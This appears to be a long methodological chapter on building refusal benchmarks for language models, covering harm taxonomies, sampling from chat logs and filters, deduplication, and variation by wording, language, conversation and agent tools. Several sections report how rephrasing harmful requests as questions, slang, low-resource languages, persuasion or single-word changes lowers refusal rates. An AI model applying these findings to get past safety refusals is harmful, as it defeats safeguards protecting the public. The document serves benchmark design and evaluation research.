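A tree forces this choice because each request has only one place in it. The alternative is to label every request separately on several axes. These could include the topic, the kind of help the user wants (such as instructions, a finished text, code or information about a particular person), and the severity of the likely harm.

In the example, one axis could record the method (deception or something else) and another what is at stake (money or personal data). The bank messages would be labelled both "deception" and "personal data", so nobody would have to decide which label matters more. The rate of 60 per cent would be reported for that combination.

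Many category trees already divide some topics by the kind of help requested. SORRY-Bench separates general advice on hacking from requests for malware code, and advice about adult content from explicit sexual writing. But it doesn't divide fraud this way, so a request for advice on running a scam is in the same category as a request for the finished letter. HarmBench (2024) sorts its items in two separate ways.

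Recording the kind of help for every topic can also prevent a wrong conclusion. In another invented benchmark, a model helps with 30 per cent of requests for finished texts and 5 per cent of requests for instructions, whether the topic is fraud or hacking:

| | Requests for texts | Requests for instructions | Fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Hacking | 20 | 80 | 10% |

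The topic itself makes no difference to how well the model does. The model seems much weaker on fraud when the items are labeled only by topic, entirely because the fraud items include more texts.

AILuminate classifies prompts by user as well as by hazard. Within each hazard, some prompts represent a naive user, who asks straightforwardly, and others a knowledgeable user, who has a basic understanding of AI safety measures. Suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly across hazards and user types. Maple and colleagues also use two separate categories, one for the harmful outcome of a request and one for the technique used to get it, because any technique can be used for any hazard and a single list of both would be full of overlaps.

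Severity is harder to label consistently. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project in which a group from Stanford's medical school graded self-harm prompts by the degree of suicidal thinking the user shows. Annotators can then judge a response by what would be safe for that user. This scale depends on clinical knowledge. A severity scale for fraud would need a different basis, such as the money at risk, so a benchmark's designers would have to justify treating a "3" for fraud as equivalent to a "3" for self-harm.

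Sorting requests along several axes takes more labour, because sorters have to agree on every label. It also spreads the items thinly. Twelve topics, four kinds of help and three levels of severity give 144 combinations, so a benchmark of 500 items would average between three and four items per combination. Some combinations would reasonably be empty because people rarely make such requests, for example for computer code to commit libel. A designer can still report rates for one axis at a time, and report rates for combinations only where there are enough items.

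Benchmark designers also have to choose which set of categories to balance their prompts across. For *SoSBench*, a benchmark on the misuse of science, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) balanced the prompts by field, writing 500 each for chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They then had a language model label all 3,000 prompts by type of risk, using a list compiled from seven developers' usage policies.

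Jiang and colleagues balanced the prompts across fields, which they call the "more principled and controllable" axis, and let the types of risk vary in frequency. Chemistry, for instance, rarely involves sexual content, fraud or privacy, so balancing the types of risk instead would have required contrived prompts that tested little.

The fields are also easier to assign. Jiang and colleagues drew up a list of hazardous terms for each field from regulations and official standards, then built each prompt around one term. For chemistry, they used substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard. Each prompt takes its field from the list that contained its term, so nobody has to infer the field from the request. LOB's compilers could similarly take a book's subject from a bibliography.

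Having the same number of prompts in each field helps readers compare how a model behaves in, for example, physics and pharmacology. As with other equal weights, though, the overall score doesn't measure danger. Readers who care about a particular type of risk have to rely on the second set of labels, where the number of prompts depends on how often that risk happened to come up.

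## Finding requests to sample from

Once the categories are settled, the designer needs requests to put in them. No complete list of harmful requests exists, so every source leaves some out. To judge a source, the designer has to find out whose requests it could include, how some were identified as harmful, and which harmful ones were missed.

Software engineering researchers often lack such a list too. In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) note that some researchers draw at random from a substitute population that isn't representative. Baltes and Ralph doubt that a random draw deserves much credit if the researcher has already excluded 99 per cent of the population.

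Most benchmark designers don't sample at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1 per cent used any random sampling. More often, designers chose items to span a range of tasks (55.2 per cent) or used a rule to select them from a larger set (46.2 per cent). Another 12.3 per cent relied only on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get, and 27.0 per cent used it for some of their items. Many benchmarks combined several methods.

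The review covers benchmarks of every kind, including mathematics and coding, so the shares for refusal benchmarks may differ. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly uncertain, with an average kappa of only 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them read.

### Public chat logs

The two best-known public logs are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to visitors who agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

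Visitors needed no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model into explicit or prohibited content. But people planning real fraud had to agree twice to the release of whatever they typed, which presumably put some of them off. WildChat may therefore contain too many people testing limits and too few with serious plans. *AI Fiction in the Wild* still considers it probably the best public dataset of its kind.

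A later edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs into 2025, but a designer who wants recent requests would have to clean up the part of the log that needs it most. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the log's daily traffic, much of which wasn't conversation. The study dropped 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses and used nothing from September 2024 onwards.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models and compare them side by side. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses the 777,453 conversations in English and describes them as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models, often starting with adversarial or explicit prompts. Some people who asked for dangerous instructions may only have wanted to see whether the model would refuse.

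The choice of models also affected what people asked. OpenAI's Moderation filter flagged users' messages in 23 per cent of the conversations with Vicuna-33B, but in only 3 per cent of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. People with harmful requests may have looked for a model that would help them. A few may also have sent the same prompt many times, since the counts include repeats. Either way, the requests logged from one set of models may not represent those that another set would receive.

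Zheng and colleagues also tried to remove conversations that contained personal information. This protects users, but it probably removed many requests to expose or harass a particular person. Both original logs are too old to show much of what people now ask of assistants that can carry out tasks on a computer.

### What the filters flag

Nobody can read a million conversations, so designers usually use an automatic filter to pick out the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues ran two filters on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12 per cent of user messages and OpenAI's Moderation filter flagged 6.05 per cent, but only 3.73 per cent were flagged by both. When the researchers read messages that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic.

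This overlap gives a rough idea of how many toxic messages both filters missed. Detoxify caught 62 per cent of the messages that Moderation flagged (3.73 out of 6.05). If it caught the same share of all toxic messages, about 13 per cent of messages were toxic, and both filters missed about a fifth of those. This estimate assumes that every flag was correct and that the two filters missed messages independently. If both tend to miss politely worded requests, the number they both missed is higher than this estimate.

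Filters also target only particular kinds of harm. Sexual content accounted for 88.5 per cent of the user messages that Moderation flagged in WildChat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 54,427 conversations, 33,968 of them for sexual content and only 863 for self-harm. The other three labels that Zheng and colleagues list are harassment, violence and hate. None of the five is meant for fraud or malware, so a polite request for help with a scam could easily pass. A designer who relied on flag counts would therefore underestimate how often people ask chatbots about fraud.

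Zheng and colleagues warned that the filter probably missed a lot. They collected 110 messages that one version had let through, most of them toxic, and tested the next version on them. That version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. These filters are old, but anyone who uses the labels published with the log still relies on them.

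A flagged request must still meet the inclusion rule, because a user who swears at the chatbot may set off a toxicity filter without asking for anything harmful.

The remedy is to read some of the requests that the filter didn't flag. Suppose a log has 100,000 requests, of which a filter flags 5,000. Readers check 500 of the flagged requests and find that 400 are harmful. They also check 1,000 of the others and find 10 harmful ones. Scaled up to the whole log, the figures are:

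| | Requests in the log | Estimated harmful requests | Model's fulfilment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5% |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 950 | 30% |

The filter missed about 19 per cent of the harmful requests. The last column is an assumption, but plausible, because wording that gets past a filter may also get past the model's own training. A benchmark drawn only from flagged requests would give a fulfilment rate of 5 per cent, whereas the rate for all harmful requests is 485 out of 4,950, or 9.8 per cent.

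Reading the unflagged requests is slow. If ten in every 1,000 are harmful, readers would have to go through about 10,000 to collect a hundred harmful ones. Finding ten in a sample of 1,000 also gives only a rough estimate of the number of missed requests in the log, which could be anywhere from about 460 to 1,750.

### Private usage data

A company's own logs avoid some of these problems, since they contain what customers typed into the product. Few outsiders see them, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to competition between companies and the proprietary nature of the data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyses logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that can't be published, then repeats the analysis on WildChat so that others can check that part.

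Even a company's logs have limits. For example, Martinez notes that *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper based on the platform's own data, does not cover every account, message and product. Accounts that a business pays for may carry different risks from personal ones. When a company closes abusive users' accounts, their later requests no longer reach its logs, and people who expect the company to watch them may take their worst requests elsewhere.

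The company usually has its own filter as well, and outsiders rarely know what it misses. A developer that reports results on "production data" should therefore say how it picked out the harmful requests and whether it kept only the difficult ones.

### Older benchmarks

Reusing requests from an old benchmark takes little effort, and someone has already judged them to be harmful. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6 per cent reused items from an earlier one. But an old benchmark contains only requests that its designers thought of or found, so a new benchmark that copies its items has the same gaps.

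Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, pooled three refusal benchmarks: 200 requests from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. When they compared the pool with AILuminate's hazards, they found nothing on privacy or on suicide and self-harm, so they wrote 30 requests themselves to fill the gap. They then removed 183 near-duplicates and five requests involving child sexual abuse material, which they had ruled out of scope. That left 875:

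| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 200 | 200 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 360 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 285 |
| Written by the researchers | 30 | 30 |

The researchers checked a pool of more than a thousand requests from three sources against an independent list and found none in two well-known categories, privacy and self-harm, which are among the nine that Wang and colleagues use. The 30 new requests only partly fill this gap, because they make up just 3.4 per cent of the pool and would barely affect a plain average.

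### Requests that people or models write

Asking people to write requests fills gaps quickly, but it doesn't show how common each kind of request is. Zhao and colleagues ran the Moderation filter over several collections of conversations: the two public logs, Open Assistant (written by volunteers), Dolly (written by experts), Alpaca (generated by a model) and ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT's users chose to share).

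| Collection | User messages flagged |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (a sample of 1,000) | 3.08% |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% |
| Alpaca | 0.01% |
| Dolly | 0.00% |

WildChat and ShareGPT both contain real users' requests to ChatGPT, but the share of requests that were flagged is nearly 40 times as high in WildChat. This is presumably because ShareGPT contains only conversations that users chose to share, and people don't share the ones that would embarrass them.

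Experts and volunteers who write general requests produce hardly any harmful ones, so a designer has to ask for those, and the instructions then determine the mix of requests. Writers are also limited to what they know. A toxicologist may write a realistic request about poisons but is unlikely to know what people ask when they want to launder money.

Models can write requests far more cheaply than people, and 31.2 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had some model-generated items. A model trained to refuse may decline to write harmful requests, or write only mild ones, and that may be why the creators of AdvBench used an "uncensored" model. Models also repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues removed 160 of AdvBench's 520 requests from their pool, or 31 per cent, against 9 per cent of StrongREJECT's. (Some of the 160 may have duplicated HarmBench's requests and not one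 another, since HarmBench kept all of its own.)

### A benchmark and a chat log combined

A designer can combine sources that have different strengths. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, needed 200 harmful requests to study how 16 models word their refusals. They drew on SORRY-Bench for its even coverage of topics and on LMSYS-Chat-1M for the way real users write.

They first ran SORRY-Bench's 440 basic requests through Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's filter with 14 categories, and kept the 353 that it classed as unsafe. This removed one in five of the requests that the benchmark's designers had considered unsafe. From the log, they kept 19,829 single-message requests in English that both Llama Guard and OpenAI's filter had flagged.

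Requiring two flags reduces false alarms but can discard much of the harmful material. In WildChat, which had a different pair of filters, only 36 per cent of the user messages flagged by either filter were flagged by both.

Li and colleagues then chose ten requests for each category, 140 in all, using SORRY-Bench first and the log where SORRY-Bench had too few. They drew another 60 from the log and allowed no category more than 25 in total. They also removed near-duplicates and harmless requests to rewrite offensive text politely. The final set has 132 requests from SORRY-Bench and 68 from the log:

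| Category | From SORRY-Bench | From the chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 8 | 17 |
| Sexual content | 10 | 15 |
| Hate | 10 | 14 |
| Sex-related crimes | 8 | 8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 10 | 5 |
| Defamation, privacy, violent crimes and code interpreter abuse | 36 | 9 |
| Elections, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, nonviolent crimes and specialised advice | 50 | 0 |

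Five of the 14 categories have no requests from the log, and 46 of the log's 68 requests fall into three categories. None of the five labels on OpenAI's 2023 filter matches any of the five empty categories, which probably explains much of the gap.

Differences in source make categories harder to compare. Every request about elections comes from SORRY-Bench, while more than half of those about hate come from users. If models refuse election and hate requests at different rates, the reason could be the topic or the source. Comparing only the SORRY-Bench requests would hold the source constant, but each category has just ten of them.

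Li and colleagues checked their results on a second set of 262 requests, 124 of them new. For the 13 models they could test again, the style of refusal hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of results. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on which requests they drew. But the new requests came from the same two sources under the same eligibility rule, so any kind of request that the filters excluded from the first set would also be missing from the second.

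### What removing duplicates does to the score

Both of these teams removed near-duplicates, as most designers do. Martinez points out that this changes what the sample represents. A request that users send 60 times counts 60 times in the log but only once after deduplication, so the sample then represents kinds of request rather than individual requests.

A hypothetical log records 100 harmful requests, only 31 of them distinct. Users sent one request 60 times, ten others twice each, and the remaining 20 once each.

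| | Model P helps with | Model Q helps with |
|---|---|---|
| The request sent 60 times | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Requests sent twice | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Requests sent once | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Score with copies (100 requests) | 16% | 64% |
| Score without copies (31 requests) | 39% | 13% |

Model Q helps with few kinds of harmful request, but one of them is very popular. P is therefore the better model for someone who cares how often users get harmful help, which the scores with copies measure. The scores without copies measure how many kinds of request a model fails on, and Q is better by that measure.

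Real logs contain copies of the same request, so benchmark designers also have to decide whether to count requests or the people who sent them. One ready-made prompt for getting around refusals appears 3,903 times in WildChat, but only 211 users sent it. Another appears fewer times (2,337) but came from more users (531). Zheng and colleagues found batches of requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M that share a template and may have come from scripts, and they left it to others to remove duplicates.

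The designer can keep both options open by storing one copy of each request, along with the number of times it occurred and the number of users who sent it. The model then needs to answer each request only once, and either score can be calculated by weighting the answers. But weighting by copies doesn't add evidence. In the example, one request determines 60 per cent of the score, so the margin of error is far wider than it would be for 100 separate requests.

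Near-duplicates need more care than exact copies. Li and colleagues compared the words in two requests and removed the longer request if the shared words made up more than 80 per cent of all the distinct words in the pair. Two requests that each have ten distinct words and differ in only one share 9 of 11, or 82 per cent, so this rule removes one of them, even though changing one word can turn a request about the user's own account into one about somebody else's. Wang and colleagues compared meanings instead, using a model to turn each request into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. This method can also treat a harmful request and a similar harmless one as duplicates. Someone should read a sample of the removed requests before discarding them.

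### Choosing sources for each aim

For a usage estimate, the product's own log should supply both the requests and their frequencies. The filter only divides the log into flagged and unflagged parts, and the designer samples from both. The designer either keeps duplicate requests or weights each distinct request by its number of copies. If the log has too few requests in a rare category to test, the designer can borrow items from a benchmark and weight the refusal rate on them by the category's frequency in the log, provided the report discloses this.

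An auditor without access to the log can use WildChat, but then the claim is about people who used a free public chatbot under WildChat's conditions. Reweighting can't help with requests that had no chance of entering the dataset, as Martinez notes, because there is nothing to reweight.

A hazard panel should start from the taxonomy. The designer looks for items in older benchmarks, adds requests from logs where they exist, and asks subject experts to write the rest. Baltes and Ralph call this deliberate selection purposive sampling and defend it where it suits a study's purpose. The designer should usually remove duplicates, because the panel is meant to cover kinds of request. Each category should draw on at least two sources if possible, so that differences between categories don't just reflect differences between sources.

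A controlled comparison can use requests from almost any source, as long as none of the models being compared had a special part in producing them. If one company's model wrote the requests, or its filter chose them, that company's models may have an advantage or a handicap. Old public requests are also riskier because, as Bean and colleagues warn, reused items are more likely to have been in a model's training data. A model could have learned to decline those exact requests while still helping with similar ones. Including some newly written, unpublished requests would help detect this.

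### What to record

Wang and colleagues made it a rule to record each request's source, the version, the download date and its identifier in the original. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, classify the origins of 129 collections by who published them, where they were released and how the prompts were produced (by people, by models or from another dataset). They allow "unknown", and had to use it for how the prompts were produced in one of the seven collections they studied most closely.

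A refusal benchmark needs a few more details. An entry for one request from an invented bank's log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and version | Customer chat log, export of 3 March 2026 |
| Identifier in the source | 48213 |
| Date of the request | 17 January 2026 |
| Written by | A customer |
| Marked as harmful by | A human reader; the bank's filter had not flagged it |
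| Copies in the source | 14, from 3 customers |
| Changes | Account number removed |

If a filter flagged the request, the entry should give the filter's version and threshold, because a later version may flag different requests. If an item was copied from an older benchmark, the designer should trace its original source where possible. Otherwise, two benchmarks that borrowed from AdvBench could look like independent evidence.

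The designer should also publish the number of requests left after each step. Baltes and Ralph argue that describing every step of the selection matters more than deciding which stage to call the sampling frame. For Li and colleagues' log requests, the record would list a million conversations at the start, 19,829 after the filters and 68 in the final set. Readers could then see that the language, length and filter requirements removed the most candidates, before anyone chose requests by topic.

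## Covering wording, language and setting

Requests in the same category can differ in wording, language and setting. One user might ask a six-word question in Kazakh about fraud, while another tells an assistant with access to a company's email to commit it. A benchmark could cover all 44 of SORRY-Bench's categories and still consist entirely of short English commands.

Biber distinguishes situational variation among texts (such as who writes to whom, why, and through what channel) from linguistic variation (the words and grammar that result). In the extract reprinted in *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance*, he argues that a corpus that misses some kinds of text will also misrepresent the range of linguistic forms. A benchmark with no requests from teenagers, for instance, probably has little teenage slang. He therefore wants corpus builders to identify both the situations and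 the linguistic features that matter before collecting texts.

Covering the situations does not guarantee that the forms are covered too. Atkins and colleagues warn that a corpus chosen entirely by external facts is liable to miss significant variation among its texts. A designer of a refusal benchmark should check both kinds, and eight dimensions cover most of what varies:

| Dimension | Kind of variation | Examples |
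|---|---|---|
| Asker | Situational | Teenager, pharmacist, bank customer |
| Purpose | Situational | Curiosity, own safety, harming someone |
| Earlier turns | Situational | None, or several harmless messages |
| Attached material | Situational | None, a photograph, a long report |
| Tools | Situational | Text only, or able to send email and run code |
| Length | Linguistic | Three words, three paragraphs |
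| Question or command | Linguistic | Question, command, statement |
| Language and dialect | Linguistic | Standard Albanian, a regional dialect |

A chatbot usually has only the wording of a request to indicate who is asking and why. A benchmark designer covers different askers and purposes by choosing whose requests to collect or by telling prompt writers whom to imagine. Earlier turns, attachments and tools are part of the test, so the tester has to supply them.

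### Imagined users

Ghosh and colleagues describe both of AILuminate's personas, the naive and the knowledgeable user, as malicious or vulnerable people. The knowledgeable user may, for example, give a misleading context for a request. The official set has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, split evenly between the personas, or about 500 each. An even split suits a comparison of the personas, but an estimate for real use would need each persona's actual share of the traffic.

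Neither persona is an expert attacker who adjusts each prompt based on the last response. AILuminate's grades therefore provide little evidence about how a system would respond to the worst-case user. Ghosh and colleagues plan to add more advanced prompting later.

The personas also group together people who need different responses. Someone in despair and someone who wants to push another person towards self-harm would both count as naive if they asked plainly. A designer who wants to distinguish them has to record the user's purpose separately from the persona.

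Another way to vary the asker is to describe them in the prompt. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of over-refusal, puts a description of a person before some tasks but not others. This isolates the effect of a stated identity, but real users rarely tell a chatbot who they are, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests.

### The 20 rewritings in SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues point out that all of AdvBench's items are commands. They wrote their own 440 basic requests as commands too, because they consider this one of the most common ways to phrase a request. They then rewrote each request in 20 ways, of which six change the writing style, five translate the request, and nine use persuasion or encoding.

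Xie and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the rewritten requests. For the more ordinary variations, the fulfilment rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Rewriting | Largest fall | Largest rise | Models that helped more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −13 | +2 | 2 of 8 |
| Slang | −11 | +12 | 4 of 8 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 | +14 | 5 of 8 |
| Misspellings | −2 | +12 | 6 of 8 |
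| French | −1 | +8 | 7 of 8 |
| Chinese | −3 | +15 | 7 of 8 |
| Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi | −58 | +60 | 4 or 5 of 8 |

Many of the changes are small. One percentage point is four or five items out of 440, so a change of a point or two may be chance. For five of the eight models, rewording commands as questions changed the result by no more than that.

The choice of language could reverse a comparison between two models. Mistral-7B helped with 67 per cent of the English commands and Gemma-7B with 18 per cent, but in Marathi Mistral-7B helped with 39 per cent and Gemma-7B with 78 per cent. Xie and colleagues explain that Mistral struggled with languages such as Marathi, so its lower rate there doesn't mean it was more careful.

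The paper reports each rewriting separately, which is wise because a plain average over the basic requests and all 20 rewritings would give the persuasive and encoded versions 43 per cent (9/21) of the weight in the score. That is a larger share than such requests have in almost any product's traffic.

### Later evidence on wording

More recent results on questions and commands suggest the opposite. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful commands from an existing benchmark in seven other grammatical forms. They tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all of them refused commands more reliably than some of the other forms. When requests took the form that a model refused least reliably, the share it helped with was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands.

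Those figures are much larger than SORRY-Bench's partly because of how Klerings and colleagues scored the responses. They sent each request ten times and counted it as fulfilled if the model helped even once. They also reported the worst of seven forms. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model, the increase was 60 points under the ten-attempt rule but 24 points with a single response. The ten-attempt figure suits a claim about a persistent user, while the single-response figure is the relevant one for someone who asks once.

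A likely cause is the training data. Klerings and colleagues examined three open training collections and found that between 59 and 87 per cent of the English prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. A benchmark written as commands therefore tests models on the form most common in their training.

Wording also affected refusals of harmless requests. Gemma-2-2B refused 25 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones when they were phrased as commands. It refused 30 per cent of the same requests when they were phrased as statements, and 8 to 17 per cent in the other forms. If a benchmark's harmful items are all commands and their harmless counterparts are all questions, a model may seem good at telling them apart when it is partly responding to grammar, so both sets need the same mix of forms.

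Vocabulary can have a similar effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that changing one word in a harmful request can make small open-weight models refuse less often. But the responses were barely more harmful, with an increase of at most 0.04 on an automatic grader's scale. Counting refusals alone would exaggerate the effect, which is another reason to score how much help a response gives.

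### Translated requests

Translation lets a designer change the language and keep the request the same. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, each in English and in a Somali translation that a native speaker had checked. He sent both versions to four small models from 2024:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in English | Helped in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
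|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |

Llama's refusals fell by 93 points in Somali, but it helped with only 12 of the requests. Most of its other responses were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language, so the fall in refusals does not by itself show a collapse in safety. Aya refused far less often in Somali and also helped less often. The 30 Somali responses that counted as help were mostly poor. Dahir found only nine that were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma.

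He then sent the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Llama gave a helpful response to 2 per cent of them and Gemma to 32 per cent. Without this control, a reader couldn't tell whether a model declined a request or failed to understand it. Any multilingual benchmark should include harmless requests in each language and have a separate scoring label for unusable responses.

Language still affects how safely some newer models respond. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests harmful requests in several languages on models that can call outside tools. When Gemma-4-31B made no tool call, between 1.7 and 24.5 per cent of its responses were harmful, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. When Qwen-3.5-27B made no tool call, none of its responses were harmful in any of the languages. A benchmark designer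 therefore can't assume that a language effect found in one model will appear in another.

### Requests written in the language itself

A translated English benchmark contains the requests that its English-speaking designers thought of. It could miss a scam that is common only in Kazakhstan, or the words that Kazakh teenagers use for drugs. Two datasets from 2026 contain requests that native speakers wrote from scratch.

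In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) present 2,951 Albanian prompts in 11 categories, with an average length of 8.7 tokens (words or pieces of words). They argue that automatic translation of English prompts misses locally relevant harms. But their prompts are in Standard Albanian and don't systematically include slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk. They warn that the dataset may underestimate the risk, since people often use informal language for harmful subjects. Writing prompts directly in a language, instead of translating them, therefore still leaves gaps in coverage if all the writers use the standard language.

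The Kazakh dataset *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) goes further with informal language. Native speakers wrote its 5,717 short prompts, many in the style of teenagers or children and some with a little Russian mixed in. About 42 per cent contain a question mark, but the share varies from 14 per cent for family problems to 77 per cent for health. A benchmark of commands would be a poor match for either category. However, the writers imagined these prompts, so the shares may differ from those in prompts young Kazakhs actually type.

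The writers changed the purpose of the requests as well as the language. In one example, a young person asks whether a job that pays people for the use of their bank card is legal. A typical English item on the same crime would come from someone who wants to launder money. The young user needs an answer, so under the draft inclusion rule the question doesn't belong in the benchmark.

This makes the headline result hard to interpret. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 28.2 per cent of a sample of 1,001 prompts, and Zaghouani and colleagues say this reveals safety gaps that English-only tests don't capture. But they didn't run the English versions for comparison, so GPT-4o might have refused just as few in English. They also acknowledge that many of the prompts seek help, so answering would often have been right.

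Translated requests are better for testing whether language alone changes a model's behaviour, while requests originally written in the local language better cover what speakers might ask. A designer can get both benefits by writing requests in the local language, then translating them into English. Ghosh and colleagues allowed AILuminate's suppliers to work in either direction, but required them to record each prompt's original language and whether a model had written or translated any of it.

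### Harm spread over a conversation

When a request is a single message, the item is the text of that message. In a conversation, each message may be harmless by itself while the responses together provide substantial help. The sampling unit then has to be the conversation, and sorters have to apply the inclusion rule to all of it. The draft rule's phrase "the text of the request alone" would become "the text of the whole conversation".

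A benchmark's score depends on whether it counts responses or conversations. Suppose a tester runs 100 harmful conversations, each with five model responses, and the model gives harmful help in 20 of them, always in its last response. The model has failed in 4 per cent of its responses and 20 per cent of the conversations. The 20 per cent figure is the one that measures how often users get the harmful help they want.

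The choice between sampling messages and sampling conversations also changes what gets into the sample. A log with 900 conversations of one message and 100 conversations of 20 messages contains 2,900 messages. If a designer draws messages at random, about 69 per cent will come from the long conversations, though these are only a tenth of all conversations. Drawing whole conversations at random avoids this, although a designer may want to include a larger share of long ones if they carry more of the risk.

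What users say next depends on the previous response, and a fixed conversation can't account for this. If the tester replays a logged conversation that includes another model's responses, the test measures how the new model continues someone else's conversation. If the tester sends only the user's messages, a later message may make no sense after a refusal. A simulated user can respond to what the model says, but the benchmark item then becomes a scenario, with a goal and rules for the simulated user. Two models given the same item will therefore receive different text.

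*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that refusal rates shift by 30 to 70 per cent when a model's input exceeds 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book. A designer who tests only short messages shouldn't apply the score to a product where users upload whole case files.

### Requests to systems that can act

An agent is a system in which a language model can take actions, such as running code or sending email, usually over several steps. A benchmark item for an agent has to include the text of the request, the tools the agent has, and what it will find when it uses them, such as the contents of an inbox.

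Refusal results from chat may not carry over to agents. Li, Fung and colleagues report that in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, GPT-4o completed between 48 and 55 per cent of the tasks when no one tried to get around its refusals. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and because AgentHarm's tasks differ from those in chat benchmarks, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of having tools. It does show that a designer can't cite a chat score in place of testing agents.

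The scoring rule has to deal with partial completion. If an agent carries out seven steps of a ten-step fraud and then stops, it has completed 70 per cent of the steps, but the victim may already have lost the money. Where one step causes most of the harm, the rule should specify that step. It should also cover both text and actions, since Gemma-4-31B sometimes gave harmful answers in text without calling a tool, and a tester who counted only tool calls would have missed them.

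One set of agent tasks also cannot represent all agent tasks. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. They got 0.10, which is below the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the benchmarks covered different risks, including direct misuse and malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. An auditor should still name the kind of agent task that a score covers.

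### Crossing the forms, sampling them or fixing one

No benchmark can include every combination of eight dimensions. A designer first decides which ones the claim needs, and for a text-only chatbot in one language that removes at least two. For the forms that remain, the designer can cross every form with every category, sample forms at random within each category, or use one form throughout. With 44 categories and 20 forms, the numbers of items are:

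| Design | Items | Items per category | Items per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten requests per category, each in every form | 8,800 | 200 | 440 |
| One request per category, in every form | 880 | 20 | 44 |
| Ten requests per category, each in one randomly chosen form | 440 | 10 | 22 on average |
| Ten requests per category, all in the same form | 440 | 10 | 440 |

SORRY-Bench uses the design with 8,800 items, made by rewriting each of its 440 basic requests in 20 ways. This design can show whether a form matters more in some categories than in others, for example whether slang changes a model's responses about drugs but not about hacking. It also takes considerable computing power, which was limited, so Xie and colleagues ran the rewritten items on only eight of their 56 models. The 20 versions of one request are also not independent pieces of evidence.

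Crossing with one request per category needs only a tenth of the items, but each category then depends on a single request. If that request is unusual, 20 rewrites of it may still not represent the category.

Sampling forms at random gives a good estimate of the overall rate for the chosen mix of forms without adding any items. It also suits a usage estimate, provided the designer draws each form as often as users write it. Suppose a model helps with 4 per cent of harmful commands and 10 per cent of harmful questions, and 60 per cent of harmful requests are questions while the rest are commands. A benchmark containing only commands would give a rate of 4 per cent, but the rate for users would be 7.6 per cent. If the shares of each form differ between categories as much as they do in the Kazakh dataset, the designer should set them separately for each category. With about 22 items per form,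 however, only very large differences between forms will be visible.

Using one form is enough for many controlled comparisons, and it keeps differences in wording from obscuring differences between topics. But the model ranking may hold only for that form, as it did for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

As a compromise, designers can write ten requests per category in one form, then rewrite one request from each category in all 20 other forms. This takes 440 + 880 = 1,320 items. The 44 rewritten requests show roughly how much each form changes the overall rate, and the 440 basic ones still cover the categories. Designers can cut the total further by dropping forms that the target population rarely uses. If they keep only five of the other forms, the total falls to 660.

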